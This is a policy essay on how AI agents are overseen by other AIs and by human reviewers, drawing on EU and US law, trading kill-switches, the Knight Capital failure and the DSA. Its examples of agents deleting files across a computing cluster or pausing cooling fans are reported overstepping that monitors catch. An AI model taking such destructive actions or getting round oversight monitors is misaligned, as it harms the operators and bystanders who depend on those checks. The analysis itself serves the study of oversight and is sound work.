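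Some methods may improve human review. Reviewers can record their own judgment before they see the machine's, or two people can assess a case independently. Airport screening software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately tells the screener whether they noticed. A company could test its reviewers in the same way by mixing invented cases into their queues.

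The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, turns many of these ideas into questions for organisations. They cover a maximum workload per shift, independent review by more than one person for decisions with legal effects, and the power to halt a whole system without fear of reprisal. The EDPS warns that oversight is no "silver bullet" and that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not be used until it is fixed. By that reasoning, if reviewers overturn a third of an overseeing AI's stops, the organisation should fix the AI rather than hire more reviewers.

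### When agents produce more than people can read

Radiologists look at one scan at a time, but an agent may take hundreds of steps while its user is away, and each step may depend on the ones before it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the usual forms of oversight fail when people use AI agents, and that extended use makes people worse at overseeing them. The user of an agent has to pursue a goal while also approving actions, checking results and anticipating side effects. After enough requests, people click "approve" without paying close attention, which researchers call approval fatigue. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do exactly what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also get less practice at the work itself, so they are less able to step in when something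 goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of skill as an irony of automation in 1983.

This position paper gathers other people's research, and some of its evidence on agents comes from users' own accounts. Its general conclusion agrees with older research on automation, but it does not measure how many errors reviewers of agents miss. It supports keeping human oversight, and recommends that developers build in deliberate pauses and clearer displays and that employers rotate reviewers and keep their skills in use.

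Suppose a company's overseeing AI checks 100,000 agent actions a day and stops 1% of them, or 1,000. At three minutes each, human reviewers would need 50 hours a day to review the stopped actions. If each reviewer can concentrate for six hours per shift, the company needs nine reviewers on duty every day. Reviewing all 100,000 actions at the same pace would take 5,000 hours a day and more than 800 people.

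The 50 hours cover only the stops. The overseeing AI also allowed 99,000 actions, some of which it should have blocked. The EDPS's checklist gives 10% as an example sampling rate for logs. Reviewing 10% of the allowed actions would mean 9,900 more reviews and 495 more hours. Even a 1% sample would roughly double the 50 hours.

Suppose also that the AI is right about 98% of its stops. Then 20 of the 1,000 are mistakes, and a reviewer who handles 120 cases in a shift will see two or three of them. People easily stop looking for mistakes when they are this rare, so planted cases are useful, though they also take up some of the reviewer's time.

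### Who should do the checking?

The rule on suspending platform workers reflects the view that a human must decide each case. A person can listen to an explanation the designers never anticipated, such as a detour around a flooded road, and a court can ask that person for reasons. The experiments and the calculation both count against requiring a human decision for every automated stop. If nine people approved 1,000 stops a day by habit, the company would have a record of human decisions, but the people affected would benefit very little.

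A defender of individual review can answer that most stops don't need it. In the example, perhaps 50 of the 1,000 stops lock someone out, withhold money they are owed or do similar harm. Reviewing each of those for half an hour would take 25 hours of staff time a day, half the time it takes to skim all 1,000. The company could identify them by simple categories, such as any stop that closes an account, so that nobody has to trust another AI to recognise a serious effect. Article 22 already points in this direction, since it covers only serious effects. But an emergency stop may have to come before the review, and the company must keep it narrow enough that nobody suffers seriously while waiting.

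Other scholars would have people set the rules and check samples while machines do the filtering. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that handles a research leader's letters and appointments, dozens of items an hour. If she approved each item, she would gain nothing from the agent. If she looked only at general patterns, she might miss a breach of confidence. They propose that she set the agent's rules and constraints beforehand, along with the conditions under which it must refer a matter to her. Afterwards she inspects the logs and the agent's reasons, and revises the rules. She remains answerable for what the agent does even when she is not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions.

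Baum and colleagues think this approach arguably fits Article 14 of the AI Act, and they seem to be right so far as the article requires oversight suited to a system's autonomy. They intend it to complement intervention during the agent's work, not replace it. But the approach does not satisfy Article 22. If the agent declines a job applicant by itself, no person has considered her case, even if someone wrote the rules carefully. Sampling does little for her either, for the reasons the ICO gives against spot checks, though the EDPS suggests making it more useful by checking more cases where the risk is high or the system is unsure. These objections matter much less for decisions that seriously affect nobody, which make up most of an overseeing AI's work.

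The boldest position is that the law should count a machine's check as a review. If an AI reviewer finds more mistakes than a tired employee does, a law that requires the employee leaves more people wrongly suspended. This argument is hard to dismiss because human reviewers can follow a machine's bad advice, as the radiologists did.

A second AI's value as a reviewer depends largely on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the first AI suspends 10,000 accounts, 500 of them wrongly. A second AI that catches 95% of those errors leaves 25 people wrongly suspended. But a second AI from the same developer, trained on similar data, may repeat the first one's mistakes. If it misses 80% of the errors, 400 people stay locked out, and the company has a record showing that two systems agreed. A company that wanted legal credit for its second AI would have to test it on cases the first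 got wrong, and regulators would need access to the results.

In the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU counted measures to correct errors among the safeguards that a law authorising automated decisions must provide, and a second AI could be one such measure. A well-tested AI could also reduce the number of people who need to appeal. Those who still need to appeal would keep their right to put their case to a human being, whom they can tell something that neither system had any reason to look for.

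## Which laws govern machine-on-machine oversight when no person is involved?

Financial regulators often require a machine to stop another machine before anyone has time to check, which is nearly the opposite of Article 22's call for human involvement in serious decisions about people. Share-trading software can send thousands of orders a second, and a faulty program can ruin its owner and distort prices for everyone else. The rules on such software protect firms and markets, so they apply whether or not a decision concerns an identifiable person.

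### Automatic limits on trading software in the EU

MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment services, regulates algorithmic trading, in which a computer sets at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out the detailed requirements for firms.

The EU's algorithmic trading rules still apply to a firm if a trader approves every order, because the computer has chosen the price or size, according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator. By contrast, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to a decision that a person has carefully reviewed.

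Suppose a company's shares trade at 40 euros and a trading firm's algorithm tries to buy 900,000 of them at 52. The firm's software must check the order automatically before it reaches the exchange. A price collar blocks orders outside a set range, perhaps 38 to 42 euros, and other limits cap the value and size of each order and the number of messages the firm sends to the exchange. The collar blocks this order without a person making the decision.

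Another check counts how many times a trading strategy has been repeated. After a set number of repetitions, the system must switch off automatically "until re-enabled by a designated staff member". Similarly, Anthropic's auto mode goes back to asking a human for approval after three blocked actions in a row.

People also decide on exceptions. If the firm still wants to send a blocked order, its risk managers must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it, for that trade only and in exceptional circumstances. ESMA calls limits such as the price collar "hard blocks" and says traders must not get around them, for instance by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. A "soft block" has a lower threshold and only warns the trader, who may dismiss the warning. A company that runs an overseeing AI could use the same distinction, for example by letting an agent's user dismiss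 a warning about a large deletion but not override a ban on deleting backups.

Once orders are in the market, the trader in charge and an independent risk control function must both monitor them in real time, with alerts that reach them within five seconds. The firm must also have a "kill functionality" that lets it immediately cancel any or all unfilled orders, so it has to know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each one. The regulation does not specify whether a person or a program triggers the cancellation. But compliance staff must always be in contact with whoever has access to the function, or have access themselves, which suggests that the drafters pictured a person triggering it.

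Managers are accountable for the system as a whole. A person designated by senior management must authorise each new algorithm before the firm uses it, and senior management must approve a validation report every year. A firm that buys its software from a vendor remains fully responsible for it. ESMA expects the contract to let the firm suspend trading without the vendor's consent.

How well the controls work is less clear. Regulators examined firms' automatic checks in 2024, after a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022. Most firms had these checks, but practices differed and were not always robust.

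The regulation also does little for anyone whose trading is stopped. A bank that lets clients trade through its connection to an exchange must be able to block their orders automatically and suspend their access. The provisions on such access do not give the client a right to an explanation or a human review. Many of these clients are companies, so Article 22 would not help them either.

### Knight Capital in 2012

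The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. The rule, set out in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), requires brokers that connect to an exchange to have controls that prevent erroneous orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits. When it proposed the rule, the SEC said the controls would have to "be applied on an automated, pre-trade basis". The rule ended naked access, in which clients sent orders through a broker's connection without passing the broker's checks. With limited exceptions, brokers must keep the controls under their "direct and exclusive control", and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

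Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, broke the rule on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, describes the day in detail.

Knight's router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold all the shares the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted those shares and did not retest Power Peg. In late July 2012 a technician installing new software missed one of the router's eight servers. The new software reused a switch that had once activated Power Peg.

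When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying that switch reached the eighth server and set off the old function. The server should have stopped once an order was filled, but without a working counter it kept sending more. In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. It was left with about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of 74 others it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

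Several automatic checks could have limited the damage:

- Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, although another part of its system had registered that the customers' orders were complete.
- The account in which the unexplained trades piled up had a limit of 2 million dollars, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop new orders.
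- Knight had no capital limit for the whole firm that would automatically block orders above it.
- The router had a cap on prices, but the cap did not apply to the 212 orders, because Knight had received them before the market opened.

Knight did have people watching. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Knight's main risk monitor relied entirely on staff to notice a problem, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing but could not quickly tell where they came from. The technicians, who had no procedure for such an incident, then removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg there too.

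The SEC (2013) announced a penalty of 12 million dollars in its first case under the rule. Knight's loss was a far stronger deterrent, since the penalty was less than 3% of it. In the settlement, the SEC also faulted the chief executive's certificate because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did comply. The chief executive, who became answerable by signing, had not noticed this drafting mistake or found the gaps in Knight's controls.

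The Knight case is strong evidence against relying on people alone to stop fast software. It is weaker evidence for AI overseers, because the checks Knight lacked were mostly arithmetic that a program can easily do, such as checking whether a customer who wanted 1,000 shares already has them. An overseeing AI often has to judge whether a command fits what a user meant, and it will sometimes be wrong. The trading rules are therefore a closer model for fixed limits on agents, such as a spending cap or a maximum number of deletions an hour, than for AI overseers.

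In 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones. None of them was the subject of a decision, but the market access rule still covered the failure.

### When an AI suspends a company's account

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 allows a machine to act first but requires people to take part in deciding any complaint that follows. Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, obliges online platforms to run a free complaint system. Users can complain for at least six months after a platform removes their content, suspends their account or stops them earning money from their posts on the grounds that the content was illegal or broke its terms. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision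 of suitably qualified people and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

The act protects each "recipient of the service", which it defines as "any natural or legal person" who uses the service (Prighter, *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*). Companies can therefore complain under the act, although the GDPR does not protect them.

Suppose Ben's bakery company uses an AI agent to post its offers on a social network, and the network's moderation AI classifies the posts as spam and immediately suspends the account. Although one AI has stopped another, Ben would struggle to rely on Article 22 because the account belongs to a company. But the company can complain under Article 20. If the complaint shows that the company's conduct did not justify the suspension, the network must lift it without undue delay. Whatever it decides, the network must give reasons and mention the option of out-of-court settlement.

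Under the Digital Services Act, the moderation AI may suspend the account before any person has looked at it, as long as staff supervise the handling of the complaint. The Dutch data protection authority objected to that sequence when Uber used it on drivers. The Platform Work Directive is also stricter than the act, because it requires a human being to make any decision to suspend a worker. "Supervision" in the act could mean that an employee reads each complaint, or that a team oversees software that answers them. The act's words "not solely" point towards the first reading, since a platform whose staff only look at weekly totals would still be deciding individual complaints by machine.

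Article 20 covers only online platforms, which store users' information and spread it to the public, and it exempts small ones. A provider that only runs agents for its customers, like the one that suspended Omar Haddad's account, is probably not an online platform. Article 20 also applies only to suspensions based on information that the user provided. If Ben's agent had posted nothing improper but had tried to open other customers' files, the network could argue that Article 20 did not apply.

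The text adopted by the Council of the EU also requires online services to explain in their terms and conditions how they use algorithms and human review to moderate content. All but small companies must report every year on the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools, and platforms must report how many decisions they reversed after complaints. A high reversal rate doesn't prove that a tool is usually wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to complain.

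### Infrastructure, products and powerful models under the AI Act

Most of the AI Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which are not binding, explain when a system's use, or the product it belongs to, makes it high-risk. Most of the uses in Annex III involve judging people, such as job applicants. But according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the guidelines, Annex III also includes safety components for critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component in a water supply system can therefore be high-risk even if it doesn't evaluate anyone.

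Recital 55 of the act describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. It excludes components that serve only cybersecurity purposes.

Suppose the data centre whose agent turned down the fans at night is critical digital infrastructure, and the overseeing AI's job is to prevent overheating. Under this description, the overseeing AI looks like a safety component, but the agent that runs the fans may not be one, because the centre cannot function without cooling. The stricter duties would then fall on the overseer and not on the system it checks. A regulator might well resist this odd result, since a faulty fan controller can also destroy servers.

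Article 14 does not require a person to approve each pause, so even a high-risk overseeing AI could pause the agent by itself within a second. An overseeing AI that only looks for signs of hacking would probably be exempt from the high-risk duties under the cybersecurity exclusion, even if it could shut down the same agent.

The product route covers, for example, an AI that halts a lift when another program gives the lift a dangerous instruction. In July 2026 the EU changed this part of the act. According to the law firm Cooley, most of the high-risk provisions no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, such as a factory robot. Manufacturers must follow the EU's Machinery Regulation instead, and the Commission has to add the relevant health and safety requirements to it. Another change, which takes effect on 2 August 2028, reduces the number of systems that count as safety components, according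 to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*. A manufacturer that classified its overseeing AI as high-risk in 2026 should therefore check whether that classification still applies.

AI that trades shares is not on the high-risk list, though the Commission reviews the list every year, as ESMA notes. A bank that used a language model to vet its algorithms' orders would mainly have to follow the trading rules.

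Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, regardless of how the models are used. These duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Nannini and colleagues explain that this category covers models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations and others that the Commission designates. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives details. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the code requires extensive measures against misuse, which the act itself covers relatively little. A developer may use an overseeing AI as one of these measures, but the act does not require one.

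An agent built on another company's model consists, in law, of a model and a system, and different companies may be responsible for each. Adding an overseeing AI brings in another system and possibly another company. If the agent and the overseer run on the same model, a weakness in that model could make the agent issue a harmful command and the overseer approve it. The model's developer and the providers of the agent and the overseer could then each blame the others. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that none of these companies knows what the others know about the technology, and that agents worsen this existing problem.

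### Five sets of rules compared

| Rules | Who or what they protect | Machine-only action | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 | Investment firms and orderly markets | Required for checks before trading; people must authorise exceptions and restart a disabled system | The investment firm, including for software it buys |
| US Rule 15c3-5 | Brokers, other market participants and the financial system | Required for checks before trading | The broker; its chief executive must certify the controls |
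| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Users of online platforms, including companies | Allowed for the first decision; limited for complaints | The online platform |
| AI Act, high-risk infrastructure and products | Health, safety and property, as well as people's rights | Allowed if people can override and stop the system | The system's provider and the organisation that uses it |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | The public, against large-scale harm | Allowed as a way to reduce risk | The model's developer |

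### Agents that no listed category covers

Many companies use agents for internal work that falls under none of these headings. Suppose a furniture maker's agent pays invoices, and an overseeing AI stops a payment of 90,000 euros to a supplier, a limited company, because the supplier's bank details have changed. The payment is not a trade, and the furniture maker is not an online platform. Nannini and colleagues class accounting agents as high-risk only where they deal with creditworthiness.

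The supplier can still sue for its money under the contract. But none of the rules in the table requires the furniture maker to explain the stop, have an employee look at it, measure how often the overseeing AI is wrong, or even have an overseeing AI. If nothing had checked the agent and it had paid the 90,000 euros to a fraudster, the furniture maker would have lost the money without breaching any of these rules.

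Agents that write and run code inside a company are in much the same position. When Anthropic's classifier stopped Claude from deleting work across the company's computing cluster, it protected Anthropic's own training jobs, and none of these rules clearly required the check. According to Recital 97 of the AI Act, the duties for models with systemic risk always apply, even though developers of other models are exempt for some purely internal uses. But those duties concern large-scale harm, and a lost training run is mainly a commercial loss.

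Cybersecurity law covers some of these cases. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires many larger organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health to manage risks to their computer systems, which could include the risk that an agent destroys data. The directive lets them choose suitable measures, so a hospital might install an overseeing AI, restrict what its agents can reach, or not use agents at all. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to software that companies sell as part of digital products, so it generally does not cover a script that an agent writes for its own company's servers.

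## Should the rules be extended to decisions that have no individual subject?

Legislators could bring the furniture maker's stopped payment and the paused cooling agent under a rule like Article 22 by dropping the requirement that the decision concern a data subject. Whether they should depends on why the rule exists. Its drafters gave several reasons, and not all of them require the decision to be about a person.

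### Why lawmakers restricted automated decisions

When the European Commission proposed the Data Protection Directive in 1990, it said that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. As Bygrave recounts, it feared that powerful organisations would base such decisions solely on a person's "data shadow", the image of that person in their files, and that the person would have no way to influence the result.

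In 1992 the Commission amended its proposal and stressed a different danger, that officials and managers may give too much weight to the output of sophisticated software because of its "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and so abdicate their responsibility. The Commission's example was an employer who rejects a job-seeker solely because of a computerised psychological test.

Bygrave also read a concern for human dignity into these comments, because an often misleading set of data may come to count for more than the person it describes. He thought that being judged by a machine could sometimes be insulting enough to count as a significant effect. On this view, the objection applies even if the machine is accurate.

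### Do the reasons apply when one AI stops another?

Dignity is the weakest argument for an extension. When an overseeing AI shuts down a cooling agent, it treats only a program as an object. The nine hundred patients who miss their appointments are harmed, but no machine has judged them. They are in much the same position as patients whose hospital loses power in a storm.

Companies fall somewhere in between. In his later chapter, Bygrave argues that the dignity rationale weakens as the connection between an organisation and its human members loosens, so it is typically weak for large companies and stronger for families and many small businesses. The rationale still partly applies if an overseeing AI stops every payment to Ben's one-man bakery company, but it is hard to see how it applies to a stopped payment to a multinational.

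Contesting a decision requires someone who knows about it and has something at stake. The furniture maker's supplier qualifies, and can explain that it did change banks. The hospital's patients have a stake but know nothing about the fans. A paused agent could generate an objection, which a company might find useful as a check on accuracy, but the agent loses nothing if the objection fails.

A right to contest also helps only against an overseeing AI's wrongful refusals. A supplier who doesn't get paid will complain, but if the AI wrongly allows a payment to a fraudster, there is no refusal for anyone to contest, although the loss may be larger.

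The Commission's worry about responsibility is much more convincing, because it concerns the people who rely on the machine. They can trust its verdict too readily whether or not the verdict is about a person. An engineer who finds that the overseeing AI has paused the cooling agent may wrongly assume that the AI had good grounds and leave the fans alone. The day before, the same engineer may have taken the absence of an alarm as proof that the agent was working properly.

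In 2000 Bygrave foresaw that software agents might become so autonomous that it would be hard to link their behaviour to any particular human. He thought it would probably still be possible to attribute the agents' decisions to people in law. A decision can usually be attributed to a company, but that doesn't mean anyone there thought about it.

This reason has limits too. In Bygrave's later formulation, humans should retain responsibility for decisions that significantly affect other humans, which would cover the hospital outage but not a blocked command on a test server. A company that suffers all the harm from its overseeing AI's mistakes also already has a motive to keep someone in charge, though that motive is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders.

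### Harms that no individual can complain of

Research on group privacy supports looking beyond the individual. Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017) observe in *Group Privacy* that data analysis usually targets a crowd, and that the individual is often incidental to it. They imagine discrimination against men with little education who live in rural areas. The law protects Joe, who is one of them, but they think this increasingly misses the real problem, which is that someone has created the group and treats it badly. If Joe cannot get a loan, his wife and children suffer as well.

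The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha also identifies harm to society as a whole. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) gives the example of a biased facial recognition system that discriminates against people of colour. The system harms each of them, but it also harms everyone else, including people it never scans, because everyone has an interest in living in a society that treats people equally.

Smuha gives three reasons why individual complaints do a poor job of protecting that interest. People often don't know that a system has harmed them. The harm to each person may be too small to be worth challenging. And people may consent to a practice that harms others.

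Neither work discusses AI systems that oversee each other, but similar problems can arise with them. Suppose many companies use the same overseeing AI, which checks 4 million payments a month and wrongly delays 0.5% of them, or 20,000, by a day. Few suppliers would go to court over a one-day delay. Suppose also that suppliers in one region receive 10% of the payments but suffer half of the wrongful delays. Their error rate is 2.5%, nine times everyone else's, and only someone with access to all the records could discover it.

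The scale of such systems strengthens the argument. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) point out that an automated system applies the same rules to everyone, so a small error can affect a large part of the population. They see the difficulty of detecting harm afterwards as a main reason to prevent it. In *Collective Societal Risks*, Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) finds that the EU's rules focus on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, and miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems.

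None of this shows that a wider Article 22 would fill the gap. Taylor and colleagues themselves doubt that rights for groups would work, because software can redefine a group in a split second and one person may belong to a thousand groups without knowing it. They write that granting rights to such groups seems "undesirable and impossible". Members of a group may also disagree with each other. For example, one "male conservative sports fan" may like the news that a website selects for him, while another objects to the label.

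Data-Pop Alliance, a research partnership on big data, notes that a group right protects people effectively only where the group has legal personality and can enforce the right. The suppliers with the high error rate may never learn of each other. Taylor and colleagues suggest letting data protection authorities investigate without a complaint, and before the processing starts. Under the GDPR, authorities can already open investigations themselves, but only where the processing involves personal data, so they still could not investigate the cooling agent.

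Smuha's argument also fits the cooling agent less well than it might seem to. By her definitions, nine hundred missed appointments are a collective harm, meaning a sum of individual harms. Society's separate interest would be broader, such as an interest in hospitals not depending on machinery that nobody is accountable for.

### How a wider Article 22 could backfire

The most obvious objection to extending Article 22 to every serious stop is that many stops would have to wait for a person. If an agent starts deleting 200 files a second and an engineer needs three minutes to read the alarm and confirm the stop, the agent will have deleted 36,000 files by then. Legislators could allow emergency stops without human confirmation, but companies could describe almost any stop as an emergency.

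This objection depends on stopping being the safe choice, but pausing the cooling agent was not safe, and an engineer who had to confirm the pause might have noticed that the fans were too slow. The objection counts against a ban on automated stops, but much less against lighter duties, and it does not count against a rule like the UK's, which lets the machine act first and requires safeguards.

A requirement of human approval would also produce more token approvals, because reviewers readily come to follow the machine. Edwards and Veale describe how consent to data sharing turned from a real protection into a formality that validates what companies do, and warn that a right to an explanation could become a similar "illusion of remedy". Routine approval of shutdowns would come close to the abdication the Commission feared in 1992.

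Finally, extending the right could weaken it for the people it already protects. Edwards and Veale noted in 2018 that data protection authorities may lack the staff and expertise to support individuals. Complaints about frozen invoices would compete for the same staff as complaints about refused loans. Courts might also read "decision" or "significant" more narrowly to avoid absurd results, which would hurt people like Omar Haddad, the suspended translator.

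Requiring a serious effect would keep out trivial cases, as supporters of extension can reply, but legislators would have to specify whose serious loss counts. If any company's serious loss counted, a data protection authority might have to rule on a dispute between two banks' trading programs.

The objections to extending Article 22 itself seem stronger than the case for it, mainly because dignity and the ability to contest a decision give little support to a rule for decisions that have no individual subject. The worry about responsibility remains, and legislators can address it by putting duties on whoever runs the overseeing AI.

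### Duties for whoever runs the overseeing AI

One option is to require each company to name a person who is accountable for its overseeing AI. For the role to be more than nominal, that person would have to approve the AI's rules and any changes to them, see what it stopped and what it allowed, and have the power to switch it off.

The EU's trading rules and its AI Act contain duties of this kind, but neither covers the furniture maker. The GDPR also does not require a company to name an individual who answers for a particular system.

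A company might name a junior employee to take the blame, so the law would need to require someone senior. Even then, naming someone would solve only part of what Smuha, following earlier scholars, calls the problem of "many hands". Harm may arise from the interaction of components that several companies built, or from the combined effect of many organisations using the same system, and a manager at one of them can't see everything that contributed to it.

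Companies could also review a random sample of their overseeing AI's actions after the event. The sample should include actions that the AI allowed. If reviewers check 300 allowed actions and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If the AI allows 99,000 actions a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 1,000 mistakes daily. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, reviewers would need about 3,000 checks without an error. At three minutes each, that is 150 hours, or roughly one person's full-time work for a month.

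Random samples will usually miss rare disasters, so reviewers would also have to examine every verdict that led to a serious loss. The EDPS's checklist suggests sampling logs, but it is only guidance. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, as Orwat and colleagues describe it, required providers to monitor high-risk systems throughout their lifetime, and the final act kept a monitoring duty. That duty doesn't require providers to sample individual verdicts, and it doesn't apply to an overseeing AI that isn't high-risk.

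The law could also give a right of appeal to whoever bears the loss, whether a person or a company. Within days, the supplier waiting for its 90,000 euros would need to learn that an automated check had stopped the payment and reach an employee with the power to release it. The right would have to cover only direct losses, or every patient affected by the outage could appeal against the pausing of a fan controller. The law would also have to let companies withhold some reasons, since a fraudster could otherwise use an appeal to learn how to pass the check.

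The Digital Services Act already gives companies a right of this kind against online platforms, and South Africa's data protection law gives them some protection against decisions based on automated profiles, but neither law would help the furniture maker's supplier.

Reports to a regulator would suit harms that are spread too thinly for anyone to appeal. The law would have to define what a company must report, by when and to whom. The NIS2 Directive already requires organisations in the sectors it covers to give an early warning of a significant cybersecurity incident within 24 hours. An outage like the hospital's could count as one. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. But these duties cover only incidents, so they would not require a company whose overseeing AI wrongly delayed thousands of payments, without causing an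 incident, to report the delays.

Smuha proposes broader measures, modelled on environmental law. A public agency would collect and publish information about AI's effects on society, as the European Environment Agency does for the environment. Before adopting an AI system, public bodies would publish an assessment for public comment. Anyone, whether or not they were personally harmed, could challenge a public body that skipped these steps, much as the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental rights, allows for environmental decisions. The AI Act includes a weaker version of this right to challenge. Under Article 85, any person or company with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the act may complain to the supervising authority, even if they were not harmed themselves.

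Smuha acknowledges that harm to the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill. Outages and delayed payments are easier to count, but a regulator would still have to decide how many delayed payments are as serious as one cancelled operation. Orwat and colleagues argue that such choices involve value judgments, and recommend scientific and political debate to give them democratic legitimacy.
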